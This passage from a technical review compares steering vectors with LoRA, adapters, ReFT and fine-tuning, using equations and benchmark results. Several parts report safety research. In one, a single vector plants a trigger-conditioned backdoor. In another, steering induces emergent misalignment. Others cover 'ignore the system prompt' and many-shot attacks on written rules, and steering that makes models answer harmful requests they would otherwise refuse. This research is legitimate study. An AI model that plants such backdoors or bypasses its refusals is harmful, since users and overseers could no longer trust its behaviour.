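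*ReFT* also tests a simpler version, DiReFT, which adds $W_2^\top(W_1h + c)$ to the activation $h$. DiReFT drops the requirement of perpendicular directions and the subtraction of the old position, as *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) explains. Apart from the constant $c$, the added term is LoRA's formula with the activation as the input.

LoRA changes a matrix that the model applies to every token, while both versions of ReFT edit activations only at the layers and tokens the developer chooses, usually the first few and last few tokens of the prompt. The model then generates its answer without further edits to its activations, much as in Zhu and Zhu's Prefix Steering.

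### From a constant vector to a full weight change

The methods can be roughly ordered by how much of what they add can depend on the input. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) write three of them as terms added to an activation: a constant for steering, $BAh$ for LoRA, and $\Delta W h + \Delta b$ for unrestricted training of a layer's weights. The table adds the methods in between.

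| What is added | Examples | What can depend on the input |
|---|---|---|
| Constant vector | Steering vector: $\alpha v$ | Nothing |
| Constant direction | Rank-one LoRA: $(a^\top x)\,b$. Heyman and Vandeputte's replacement model | The strength |
| Low-rank edit | LoRA: $BAx$. LoReFT: $R^\top(Wh + c - Rh)$. Bottleneck adapter: $W_2\,\phi(W_1u)$ | Strength and direction, within a few dimensions |
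| Full weight change | Full fine-tuning: $\Delta W x + \Delta b$ | Strength and direction, in all dimensions |

This describes the change where the method makes it, before later layers act on it. The order is also not strict, because even a full change to one matrix adds a linear function of the input, so it can't reproduce an adapter that responds to $(3, 0)$ and ignores $(-3, 0)$.

The strength of a weight update can be adjusted after training, just as a steering vector's can. Xu and colleagues multiplied a vector, a LoRA and a full change to one matrix by a number that they could vary. For all three, the preference of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B for the target concept at first rose roughly in proportion to this number and then levelled off.

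### Why the names can mislead

Researchers do not agree on how to distinguish steering from adapters. Ostermann and colleagues define steering as adding something to the activations while the model runs, and they treat adapters, LoRA and soft prompts as separate methods. Their definition does not specify whether the addition may depend on the input.

Adila and colleagues, who also work out when a small weight change and an edit of the activations have the same effect, call their method "post-block steering". It changes the residual stream after each layer to

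$$h + W_2\,\phi(W_1h)$$

This is a bottleneck adapter in a new place, and the paper uses that term for the formula. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) discusses Heyman and Vandeputte's edit under the heading of steering vectors, although the edit's strength varies from token to token.

Papers also use the word "adapter" in different ways. The "shift adapter" of Gröger and colleagues is one trained vector per layer, the same for every input and token, so it is a set of trained steering vectors. *ReFT* classes a method called RED as an adapter because RED edits the activations at every token, whereas ReFT edits them at only a few. *Adapters* (2023), which describes a widely shared software library, uses the word for any method that trains few parameters and keeps them in a separate module.

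If the term a method adds contains the activation, the method can treat inputs differently, so its results don't show what a steering vector can do, even if the paper calls it steering. Adila and colleagues report that post-block steering with an adapter comes within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning on average. When they trained a single vector in place of the adapter's two matrices, the average shortfall was 1.7 to 4.7 points, depending on the model.

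## When a trained weight change amounts to adding a vector

Changing a weight matrix from $W$ to $W + \Delta W$ adds $\Delta W h$ to its output, where $h$ is the input activation. Because this term depends on $h$, a fixed steering vector can replace the weight change only if $\Delta W h$ is nearly the same for every input, or if later layers compensate for the difference. Some researchers have compared the two kinds of change mathematically, while others have measured how much of a fine-tuned model's new behaviour a fixed vector can reproduce.

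### A small change inside the MLP

Adila and colleagues begin with the kind of MLP that Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use. It projects its input $h$ to the larger width with two matrices, $W_g$ (the gate) and $W_u$. It then multiplies the results entry by entry, written $\odot$, and projects the product back with an output matrix $W_d$:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_d\,m, \qquad m = \phi(W_g h)\odot (W_u h)$$

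Suppose an operator adds a small vector $\Delta h$ to the input. If we ignore terms that shrink with the square of $\Delta h$, the output changes by

$$W_d\big[\phi'(W_g h)\odot (W_u h)\odot (W_g\,\Delta h) + \phi(W_g h)\odot (W_u\,\Delta h)\big]$$

where $\phi'$ is the slope of the non-linear function $\phi$. If training changes the three matrices slightly instead, the output changes by

$$W_d\big[\phi'(W_g h)\odot (W_u h)\odot (\Delta W_g\,h) + \phi(W_g h)\odot (\Delta W_u\,h)\big] + \Delta W_d\,m$$

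The parts in brackets have the same form, with $\Delta W_g h$ in place of $W_g\Delta h$ and $\Delta W_u h$ in place of $W_u\Delta h$.

Take an MLP in which every quantity is a single number, with $W_g = 1$, $W_u = 3$, $W_d = 0.5$ and a function $\phi$ that leaves positive numbers unchanged. For $h = 2$, the output is $0.5 \times 2 \times 6 = 6$. If training raises $W_g$ to 1.05 and $W_u$ to 3.15, the output becomes 6.615, and adding 0.1 to $h$ has exactly the same effect. But for $h = 4$, matching the weight change requires adding 0.2. The equivalent $\Delta h$ grows with the input, so no constant addition matches the weight change for both inputs.

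In a real MLP, the terms match in form but may differ in value. Matching every entry in the 8-billion-weight Llama model would require solving 28,672 equations with only 4,096 unknowns.

The last term, $\Delta W_d\,m$, has no counterpart in the steering formula. Suppose one entry of the residual stream encodes formality, and the corresponding row of $W_d$ is zero, so the MLP never writes to that entry. Changing $W_d$ can make the MLP write there, but changing the MLP's input cannot. Adila and colleagues conclude that an edit after the MLP can account for weight changes that an edit before it cannot.

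### Editing the output of the whole layer

Training can also change the attention sublayer, whose output bypasses the MLP through the residual stream. Adila and colleagues found that in a small Llama model, the MLP's output was only 40% to 70% as large as the whole layer's. Their post-block steering therefore edits the stream after both sublayers have added their outputs.

Adding a fixed vector $v$ to the MLP's output gives the same result as adding it to the residual stream after the block. The location matters only when the edit depends on its input, because a post-block edit can use everything in the stream rather than just the MLP's output.

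Even a post-block edit cannot reproduce every weight change, and some edits have no equivalent weight change. Adila and colleagues give the example of a layer that outputs $x + F(x)$, where $x$ comes through the residual stream and $F(x) = \max(0, x)$ comes from the MLP. The table gives numbers for this example and includes a fixed vector for comparison.

| Change | Possible outputs | Example | Result for $x = 2$ | Result for $x = -2$ |
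|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $x + F(x)$ | | 4 | −2 |
| MLP output weights | $x + \alpha F(x)$ | $\alpha = 2$ | 6 | −2 |
| Linear post-block edit | $\beta\,(x + F(x))$ | $\beta = 2$ | 8 | −4 |
| Both together | $\gamma_1 x + \gamma_2 F(x)$ | $\gamma_1 = 2$, $\gamma_2 = -1$ | 2 | −4 |
| Fixed vector | $x + F(x) + v$ | $v = 1$ | 5 | −1 |

Changing the output weights rescales $F(x)$ but leaves $x$ alone, so the result for −2 never changes. The post-block edit multiplies the whole sum $x + F(x)$, so it cannot change the two parts separately. Both changes together can produce any combination of $x$ and $F(x)$.

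The proof holds $F$ fixed, so it covers only changes to the MLP's output weights. Full fine-tuning can also change the weights inside $F$. An MLP with a second unit could compute $\max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$, which equals $x$, and so could rescale $x$. Weight changes are therefore less limited in practice than the example suggests.

### How close the edits come to full fine-tuning

Adila and colleagues trained a rank-8 post-block edit at every layer and tested it on six tasks: three common-sense reasoning tests, two mathematics tests and ListOps, in which the model works out the value of a long nested expression. The edit's average accuracy was 0.2 points below full fine-tuning on Llama 3.2 1B, 0.7 below on Gemma 3 1B and 0.9 below on Qwen 3 4B. On Llama 3.1 8B, it beat full fine-tuning on several tasks, including ListOps, where it scored 1.9 points higher.

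On Qwen 3 4B, LoRA averaged 1.7 points above the post-block edit and 0.8 points above full fine-tuning, although the paper's abstract states that the method consistently outperforms LoRA. LoRA trained about ten times as many parameters as the edit. On Gemma, the edit's lead came entirely from ListOps, where LoRA scored 12.2 points below full fine-tuning and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.3 points between runs. On the other five tasks, LoRA averaged about a point higher than the edit.

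The next table compares smaller edits with LoRA. Its figures are average differences from full fine-tuning, in percentage points. The "single vector" method trains one steering vector per layer, or 0.001% to 0.003% of the model's parameters. LoFiT, an earlier method with a similar number of trained parameters, trains small changes to the outputs of attention heads.

| Model | LoRA, rank 8 | Post-block edit, rank 1 | Single vector | LoFiT |
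|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.2 | −2.8 | −2.6 | −7.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −1.7 | −1.5 | −4.7 | −4.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +0.8 | −2.4 | −3.4 | −2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.1 | −0.9 | −1.7 | −9.2 |

LoFiT outperformed the single vectors slightly on Gemma and more clearly on Qwen. Its poor average on Llama 3.1 8B comes mostly from Winogrande, where it scored 48.7% on questions with two possible answers.

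The gap between a constant vector and a rank-1 edit, whose strength depends on the input, varied by task. On Gemma's yes/no questions, the vectors scored 74.2% and the rank-1 edit 83.1%, almost the same as full fine-tuning. On ListOps with Qwen, the vectors scored 65.3%, the rank-1 edit 63.6%, the rank-8 edit 74.0%, and full fine-tuning 77.1%. Changing the strength was evidently not enough for ListOps, which seems to need changes in several directions.

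Adila and colleagues also tested the larger edit with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns from their scores. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B improved from 10.2% to 84.3% with a linear post-block edit and to 81.5% with LoRA. Because the starting score was so low, part of the gain may have come from learning to finish in time or to give the answer in the expected format. The test did not include single vectors, so it shows only that input-dependent edits can work well with reinforcement learning.

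### Training weights and activations together

Since each kind of change can do things the other cannot, Adila and colleagues trained a LoRA and a post-block edit together. At first this brought little benefit, because both modules learned to push the activations in the same directions. According to their analysis, both modules respond to the same remaining error early in training, so the main directions of their updates coincide if the layer's output and the MLP's internal activations relate to that error in similar ways.

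The remedy is to restrict the edit to directions that the LoRA does not use. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the outputs of LoRA's matrix $B$, the method replaces the edit's output matrix $W_2$ with

$$(I - VV^\top)\,W_2$$

The paper's introduction reports gains of up to 3.8% over either method alone. The largest gain over LoRA in the results is 3.8 points, on yes/no questions with Llama 3.2 1B, where joint training scored 88.5% and a rank-8 LoRA scored 84.7%. But the edit alone scored 86.2%, and a rank-16 LoRA, with slightly more parameters than the joint method, scored 88.4%. Across nine combinations of model and task, joint training had the best score outright in three, by at most 0.6 points, and tied for best in two. The two modules can express more together, as the algebra shows, but these results give little evidence that the tasks required it.

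### From a LoRA to a steering vector

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, start with a trained LoRA and derive a steering vector from it. They multiply the weight change by a number $s$, so that $s = 0$ gives the original model and $s = 1$ the fine-tuned one. For an input $x$, the activation at layer $\ell$ is then approximately

$$h_\ell(x, s) \approx h_\ell(x, 0) + s\,\frac{\partial h_\ell}{\partial s}(x, 0)$$

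The derivative is the direction in which the activation starts to move as the LoRA is turned on. It still depends on the input, so they average it over $M$ prompts:

$$v = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\partial h_\ell}{\partial s}(x_j, 0)$$

This average is the constant vector with the smallest mean squared distance from the individual derivatives.

The rank-one update described earlier adds $b$ to requests from the library's customers and nothing to requests from colleagues, so its derivative is $b$ for customers and zero for colleagues. If half of the prompts come from each group, the average derivative is $0.5b$. Adding this average to every request makes the assistant half as formal as intended with customers and more formal than intended with colleagues.

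The method has two sources of error, and Kunda and colleagues bound both. One is curvature, because the activation may not move in a straight line as $s$ grows. For a single behaviour, this error is at most

$$\frac{s^2}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\max\left|\frac{\partial^2 h_{\ell,i}}{\partial s^2}\right|$$

where the sum runs over the entries of the activation and the maximum over strengths between 0 and $s$. The other error comes from averaging. Its mean square is at most $L^2Q^2/2$, where $L$ is the largest distance between two of the inputs and $Q$ is the fastest rate at which the derivative changes with the input. In the library example, the path is straight and the curvature error is zero, but the averaging error is $0.5b$ for every request. The bounds apply to activations at one layer and do not say how much the text will differ.

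Vectors for several behaviours can simply be added together. To make this more accurate, Kunda and colleagues developed HeRD-Merging, which trains a small correction to the weights for each combination of LoRAs. It limits the corrections so that the movement of the activations is straighter and depends less on the input. Each correction also yields a steering vector for its combination.

They tested this on three behaviours: answering through an elaborate analogy, using bullet points and writing in archaic language. For each behaviour, they trained a LoRA on each of three small models, using examples written by GPT-5.5. They then asked for the behaviours alone, in pairs and all together, and used classifiers to check whether each requested behaviour appeared. The table gives success rates averaged over the three models and all of these combinations.

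| Method | Analogy | Bullet points | Archaic language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means vector (CAA) | 2.1% | 42.9% | 37.3% | 27.4% |
| Vector from LoRA | 20.2% | 63.5% | 44.2% | 42.6% |
| Vector from LoRA, with HeRD-Merging | 19.8% | 65.9% | 53.6% | 46.4% |
| Merged LoRAs, with HeRD-Merging | 74.8% | 94.4% | 70.6% | 79.9% |

The vectors derived from LoRAs did better on average than each of the five other steering methods, but the lead came mainly from one model. With HeRD-Merging, they averaged 64.7% on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, compared with 25.4% for the best of the other methods. The lead was only 3.3 points on Mistral 7B and 0.7 on Gemma 4 E2B. The other methods used settings from their original papers, and several of their sample answers on Mistral are nonsense, so they might have done better with steering strengths chosen for these models.

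The larger gap is between the vectors and the LoRAs they came from, partly because the vectors acted at one layer and the merged LoRAs at all of them. Adding a vector at every layer raised the average on Qwen to 81.2%, against 92.4% for the merged weights. But on Gemma the average rose only to 34.3%, against 68.5%, and on Mistral it fell to 35.4%, against 78.9%. Analogies did worst, with a success rate of 0.3% on both Gemma and Mistral. An analogy has to suit the question and develop from sentence to sentence, so adding a constant vector may be a poor substitute for the weight change.

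### Training a vector for the same task

Training a vector for the same task is a less strict test than deriving one from a finished weight change. Xu and colleagues trained a full change to one matrix, a LoRA and a steering vector on the same data. On a personality test for psychopathy, the unmodified Gemma 2 9B scored 50%. It scored 100% with either weight change, 97% with the trained vector and only 53% with a difference-in-means vector. Ratings for power-seeking, on a scale from 0 to 4, rose from 1.87 to 3.50 with the full matrix change, 3.41 with LoRA, 3.30 with the trained vector and 2.95 with the difference-in-means vector. On Qwen2.5 7B, the trained vector again scored close to the weight changes, while the difference-in-means vector scored lower.

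As mentioned earlier, Xu and colleagues also scaled each change by a multiplier $m$ and found similar curves for all three. They fitted the log-odds of an answer that shows the target trait, against one that does not, with

$$(\alpha m + \beta)\,D(m) + k$$

where $D(m)$ lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the activations move away from the region the model is used to. The formula fits all three methods closely, usually explaining more than 95% of the variation. However, it has nine adjustable constants, most of them inside $D(m)$, so many smooth curves would fit it. The similar curves suggest that the methods respond to strength in similar ways, but two methods can share a curve and still change different activations.

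*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* tests a harder skill, solving mathematics problems. It uses reinforcement learning to train either one vector per layer, a rank-4 LoRA or all the weights. The table gives the accuracy for each after training and testing on GSM8K.

| Model | Before training | Full fine-tuning | Vectors | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.6% | 78.9% | 73.8% | 76.5% |
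| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 29.3% | 86.5% | 79.9% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1% | 76.5% | 70.4% | 74.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 85.4% |

The vectors achieved at least 88% of full fine-tuning's gain on each model. On MATH, a harder set of problems, they achieved 80% to 92% of the gain on three models. On the fourth, Qwen2.5 1.5B, they scored 51.4%, compared with 44.5% for full fine-tuning. The experiments covered few training settings, so this result may partly reflect a poorly tuned baseline.

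The paper presents these results as evidence that the models could already reason and that the vectors only brought out this ability. But an answer counted only if it was correct and inside a box, so a correct answer in any other format scored zero. Some of the rise from about 1% must therefore come from formatting. Sinii and colleagues later found that such vectors also transfer to other models in the same family.

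LoRA did better than the vectors in most tests where the vectors fell short of full fine-tuning, which suggests that some of the gain the vectors missed depended on the input. The paper concludes that LoRA always closes this gap, but on MATH with Llama 3.1 8B it closed only part of it, scoring 24.3% compared with 22.1% for the vectors and 27.4% for full fine-tuning.

### When a LoRA has learned almost a constant

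Fine-tuning sometimes teaches a model a conclusion that its training examples only imply. For instance, a model trained to choose the risky option in many scenarios may later describe itself as risky. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* proposes that a LoRA does this mainly by adding a constant vector for a general concept, such as risk, to the model's activations.

The evidence comes from a LoRA on one MLP output matrix of Gemma 3 12B. The vectors that the LoRA added to different tokens nearly always lay along a single line. But this comparison ignored their signs and lengths, so it doesn't show that the LoRA added the same vector to every token. A stronger test was to extract one vector from the LoRA and add it at a fixed strength. On a task where the model had to identify a hidden function such as $3x + 2$, this worked about as well as the LoRA in early layers,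 though less reliably.

Steering vectors trained from scratch did at least as well as the LoRA in the tests of risk, hidden functions and hidden city names. In the last two tests, however, the method added a constant vector only at tokens chosen in advance, those of the code name that stood for the function or city.

Many different vectors could produce this effect. Subtracting the activation for "City 12345" from the activation for the real city's name gave a vector that also worked in early layers. The trained vectors pointed in quite different directions from these difference vectors, and vectors from separate training runs were also not very similar to one another. A low cosine similarity between two vectors therefore does not show that they have different effects.

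Surprisingly, adding a single vector can produce a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Researchers trained a vector to make the model choose risky options when the trigger was present and safe options otherwise. Although they added the same vector at the last token of every prompt, the model chose as intended on close to 100% of new examples of the same kind.

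A constant vector can have this effect because it changes the last token's queries. The altered query may attend to the trigger and pick up a value that favours risk, which isn't there to pick up when the trigger is absent. When the researchers restored the original queries at all layers, the backdoor stopped working, which supports this explanation. The library's assistant could perhaps learn to be formal only with customers in the same way, if every customer's request contained a recognisable word.

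The experiment tested whether the model had drawn the implied conclusion by checking whether it reported having a backdoor. It did not do so with either the vector or the LoRA. The experiment shows that a constant vector can produce one simple conditional behaviour, but because the LoRA also failed the test, it does not show which conclusions need a weight change.

### Averaging what fine-tuning changed

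The difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's can serve as a steering vector. Earlier research found that training a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a steering vector could produce this effect in the original model.

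They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 coding requests, subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the differences at each layer. They then added these vectors to the original model at a few layers, at a strength of 3, while it processed the prompt and began its answer. Vectors from a model fine-tuned on secure code did not have a comparable effect, so the harm did not come simply from disturbing the activations.

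With the insecure-code vectors, all six models tested gave harmful answers more often. On one safety benchmark, Qwen3.5 27B's rate of harmful answers was zero originally, 19.8% after fine-tuning and 23.3% with steering. For Llama 3.1 8B, the three rates were 2.2%, 0.6% and 20.5%. All six steered models gave harmful answers more often than their fine-tuned counterparts, so steering did not reproduce fine-tuning faithfully. Harmful answers from the fine-tuned models also often contained irrelevant code, while those from the steered models contained much less.

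A test of different strengths on Qwen3.5 27B is also hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning amounts to adding this vector. At a strength of 1, which adds the average difference at its actual size, only 0.3% of answers were harmful. The rate peaked at 37.4% at a strength of 2.5, then fell to zero at 5 only because the text had become incoherent. The direction of the average difference evidently matters, but adding it at its actual size in a few layers left out most of what made the fine-tuned model misaligned.

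*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* compares averaging and training as ways to find steering vectors, though in image generators rather than language models. For each of six models improved by reinforcement learning, it tries to reproduce the gain by adding vectors to the original model's activations, using the same vectors for every prompt and token. Averages of the activation changes recovered 12% to 79% of the gain, while vectors trained to match the improved model's output recovered 90% to 96%.

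For a model that had learned to draw legible text, the averages recovered only 22% of the gain, while the trained vectors recovered 94%. When the researchers removed the part of the trained vectors that pointed along the averages, the remainder kept 96% of the trained vectors' gain, so the averages did not fall short merely because they were too weak.

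## Direct comparisons of effectiveness

Most of the experiments so far tested whether one method can imitate another, not which works best on the same task. Older benchmarks give only a partial comparison. *ReFT* compared LoReFT with prefix tuning, adapters and LoRA. LoReFT did best on common-sense questions, adapters and LoRA did better than LoReFT on arithmetic, and prefix tuning came last on both. Neither test included a fixed steering vector.

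### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares how well steering vectors, fine-tuning and text prompting make a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated requests. The concepts come from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn, without labelled data, to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions at a time out of many thousands. Researchers call each direction a feature, and a language model writes a label for it. *AXBENCH* uses 500 of these labels for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two layers in Gemma 2 9B.

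Each concept has 144 training examples. In half of them, GPT-4o-mini answers a request and brings the concept in. In the other half, the model to be steered answers normally. A language model then judges the steered answers to new requests on three points, giving each a 0, 1 or 2: how well the answer includes the concept ($s_c$), how well it responds to the request ($s_i$) and how fluent it is ($s_f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

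$$\frac{3}{1/s_c + 1/s_i + 1/s_f}$$

An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets an overall score of 1.5. A zero on any point makes the overall score zero, as when a reply dwells on the bridge and ignores the request. The lowest overall score above zero is 1, for three scores of 1, so a method that averages 0.24 must have scored zero on at least 76% of its answers.

Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths per concept for the methods that add a vector. They picked the best strength on five requests and reported its score on five others. Text prompting, LoRA and LoReFT have no strength setting, and they ran these once on each request. A language model wrote the prompting instruction for each concept. In the table, each model's figure is the mean of the scores at its two layers.

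| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| Rank-one ReFT | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |
| Trained steering vector | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.026 |

Text prompting led only on the larger model, since LoReFT did equally well on the smaller one. Full fine-tuning averaged 0.676, but Wu and colleagues had the resources to run it only on the smaller model and for 20 concepts.

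Despite its name, rank-one ReFT, which Wu and colleagues introduced, steers with a fixed vector. During training, the vector's strength depends on the text, because it is the average of the largest values of $v^\top h$ in the sequence. For the test, they instead added $\alpha v$ with one strength per concept, as they did with the difference-in-means vector. The scores of fixed vectors in AxBench therefore range from 0.026 to 0.543, depending on where the vector comes from.

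The difference-in-means vector did much better on AxBench's other task, recognising whether a text contains the concept. It was among the best methods there, slightly ahead of asking a language model. Evidently, a vector can separate two sets of texts very well and still steer a model poorly when added to its activations.

The trained steering vector's near-zero score is odd, because Wu and colleagues trained it with the same language-modelling loss as LoRA. Their only comment on the cause is that the vector was hard to steer with when its length was fixed at 1. But they also say that they exempted this vector from that constraint, which they applied to the other learned directions, so it is unclear how much the constraint explains. A mismatch in strength may have contributed, because they added the vector unscaled in training but multiplied it in the test by factors they had not used in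 training.

### What better training changed

Four months later, several of the same researchers trained steering vectors on AxBench again, in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. This time they multiplied the vector by a randomly chosen strength during training so that it would work over a range of strengths. They also did 72 training runs for each combination of method and loss on the Gemma 2 models to find good settings. With the plain language-modelling loss, the trained vector averaged 0.65 on these models, up from 0.026. The original score was low because of how the vector was trained, so it didn't show how well adding a constant vector can work.

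Their new loss, RePS (Reference-free Preference Steering), raised the average further, to 0.72. Like BiPO, it learns from pairs of answers to a question $q$, here an answer $r_T$ that contains the concept and an ordinary answer $r_O$. The researchers suspected that BiPO's comparison with the unsteered model holds the vector back when the target is something the model would almost never write, such as an answer about programming that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. RePS compares the two answers directly:

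$$\Delta^{+} = \frac{\beta^{+}}{|r_T|}\log p(r_T\mid q;\,\alpha v) - \frac{1}{|r_O|}\log p(r_O\mid q;\,\alpha v)$$

Here $|r|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The weight $\beta^{+}$ is the larger of 1 and the gap between the log-probabilities of $r_O$ and $r_T$ in the unsteered model, so an answer to which the model assigns a very low probability gets more weight.

A second term, $\Delta^{-}$, swaps the roles of the two answers and trains the vector for suppression. Instead of adding $v$, it removes whatever part of the activation points along $v$:

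$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{\max(0,\, v^\top h)}{\|v\|^2}\, v$$

With $v = (1, 0)$, this turns $(3, 1)$ into $(0, 1)$ and leaves $(-2, 1)$ unchanged. The full loss is the average of $-\log\sigma(\Delta^{+}) - \log\sigma(\Delta^{-})$.

The next table gives the results by model size. The Gemma 2 figures are again means over two layers. The Gemma 3 scores are not comparable with them, because the researchers tested the Gemma 3 models on 100 concepts and allowed answers of up to 768 tokens instead of 128.

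| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 1.49 | 1.55 |
| Steering vector, language-modelling loss | 0.62 | 0.68 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| Steering vector, RePS | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.44 |

On the 2-billion-weight model, LoRA, LoReFT and the RePS vector at layer 10 all beat text prompting, with the RePS vector scoring 0.756 against 0.698 for prompting. On the three larger models, every other method scored far below prompting. BiPO's vectors scored about 0.2 on the Gemma 2 models. RePS clearly outperformed the language-modelling loss on the smaller models but had almost no advantage on the 12-billion-weight one.

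The vectors also did as well as or better than LoRA and LoReFT on the three larger models, although those methods had rank 4, acted at four layers and could vary their changes with the input. This extra flexibility seems to help little in getting a model to bring up a topic. But the very low LoReFT scores on Gemma 3 look more like failed training than a limit of the method, and the researchers say that a longer search for settings might improve the scores of both methods.

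### Suppressing a concept under attack

Subtracting the same vector should keep a concept out of the answers. To test this, the researchers rewrote the requests to invite the concept and replaced the concept score $s_c$ with $2 - s_c$. They compared subtraction with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the request) that told the model to avoid the concept. The system prompt worked better on every model. On Gemma 3 it scored 1.30 (12B) and 1.26 (27B), while the RePS vector scored 1.04 and 1.03.

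The ranking reversed when the user's message told the model to ignore the system prompt, with the RePS vector outperforming the system prompt. The researchers tested this with 20 rules that a program can check. The system prompt scored 0.43 on the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.28 on the 27-billion-parameter model, while the RePS vector scored 0.87 and 0.73. The researchers also tried putting the system prompt after the request, which they intended as a stronger defence, but its scores fell to 0.17 and 0.14. They note that better models are better at following instructions, including an instruction to disregard an earlier one.

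A second attack filled the context with sample exchanges that broke the rule. As the number of examples grew, the vector on the 12-billion-parameter model resisted the attack much better than a system prompt placed before the request, and about as well as one placed after it. This is expected because a system prompt, unlike an added vector, competes for attention with the rest of the context. However, both attacks target a written rule, so these tests don't show whether an attacker who knew about the vector could find phrasings it does not cover.

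### Relabelling sparse autoencoder features

AxBench also cast doubt on sparse autoencoders, whose features had seemed a promising source of ready-made steering vectors. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, attributed much of the poor performance to the features' labels. They ran Gemma 2 9B over posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each question by subject. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and matched the feature with the tag it predicted best. They dropped rare tags, along with features that scored poorly on a measure of how well they steer, then kept the 50 best matches from each forum.

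They then steered by clamping, which holds a feature's activation at a chosen value $\alpha$. If the feature's current activation is $z$ and its direction is $d$, clamping changes $h$ to

$$h + (\alpha - z)\,d$$

Most features are inactive on most tokens. There $z$ is zero, and clamping adds the constant vector $\alpha d$.

With tags from several of the forums, the features scored close to LoRA's original AxBench result of about 0.6 on this model. They remained below text prompting, even though the paper's subtitle says that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. The comparison with LoRA is also loose because LoRA was scored on the original concepts. Forum tags such as "baseball" are probably easier, since prompting also scored higher with them. Jørgensen and Hansen list choosing a separate strength for each feature as one of their improvements, but Wu and colleagues had already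 done this for each concept.

The concept score alone gives better evidence for their explanation. Steered answers contained the concept much less reliably than prompted ones with the original labels, but most of that gap closed with the new labels. Easier concepts would help both methods, so the smaller gap suggests that many of the original labels described the wrong thing.

Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge gave a concept score of 0 to some answers that plainly included the concept. This problem could affect every score on AxBench. They do not recommend steering with features in practice because they regard it as controlled damage to the model.

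### Ten training examples

Behaviours other than mentioning a topic may favour other methods, and so may a shortage of data. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, compared methods on 11 varied tasks with only ten training pairs of request and answer for each. Their own method, CLAS, edits the activation after every layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + (c^\top h + c_0)\,d$$

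The direction $d$ comes from a classifier trained on up to 200 prompts, each labelled for whether it contains the concept. Gradient descent on the ten pairs sets the vector $c$ and the number $c_0$. If $c$ were zero, the edit would be an ordinary steering vector. The researchers also tested an ordinary steering vector, using the same directions and a single strength, chosen by trial, for all layers. They trained LoRA and ReFT, both at rank one, on the same ten pairs.

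The table shows the success rates for seven of the tasks on Qwen2.5-7B. Only the text-prompting column includes a written instruction for the task.

| Task | No instruction | Text prompting | Fixed vectors | CLAS | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use overly complex words | 7% | 85% | 69% | 89% | 32% | 31% |
| Make a text positive | 5% | 94% | 92% | 96% | 73% | 92% |
| Solve maths step by step | 32% | 90% | 30% | 88% | 76% | 84% |
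| Translate from English | 38% | 96% | 51% | 77% | 98% | 98% |
| Avoid repetition | 0% | 98% | 10% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| Refuse toxic requests | 83% | 68% | 96% | 97% | 100% | 94% |
| Answer harmful requests | 14% | 13% | 76% | 88% | 1% | 0% |

Fixed vectors did well on sentiment and refusal and reasonably well on vocabulary, but on step-by-step mathematics they were no better than no steering. Averaged over the four models, CLAS beat them by 34 points on mathematics, 22 on translation and less than 2 on sentiment, but trailed them by 5 on complex vocabulary. Formality is more like vocabulary and sentiment than mathematics, which is encouraging for the library's assistant.

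Fixed vectors clearly beat a written instruction only in the last two rows, where they did so on all four models. Chat models are trained extensively on when to refuse, and a sentence in the prompt may do little to override that training.

Hsu and colleagues leave harmful requests out of their main comparison with LoRA and ReFT because neither method succeeded on more than 2% of them. On the other ten tasks, CLAS averaged 86.3% on Qwen2.5-7B, which was no better than text prompting (86.8%) but better than LoRA (78.8%), ReFT (76.8%) and fixed vectors (64.0%). On the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, ReFT scored highest at 65.1%, followed by LoRA at 62.4%, CLAS at 58.3%, prompting at 55.9% and fixed vectors at 52.5%. Small gaps on any one task mean little because each task had only 50 test requests.

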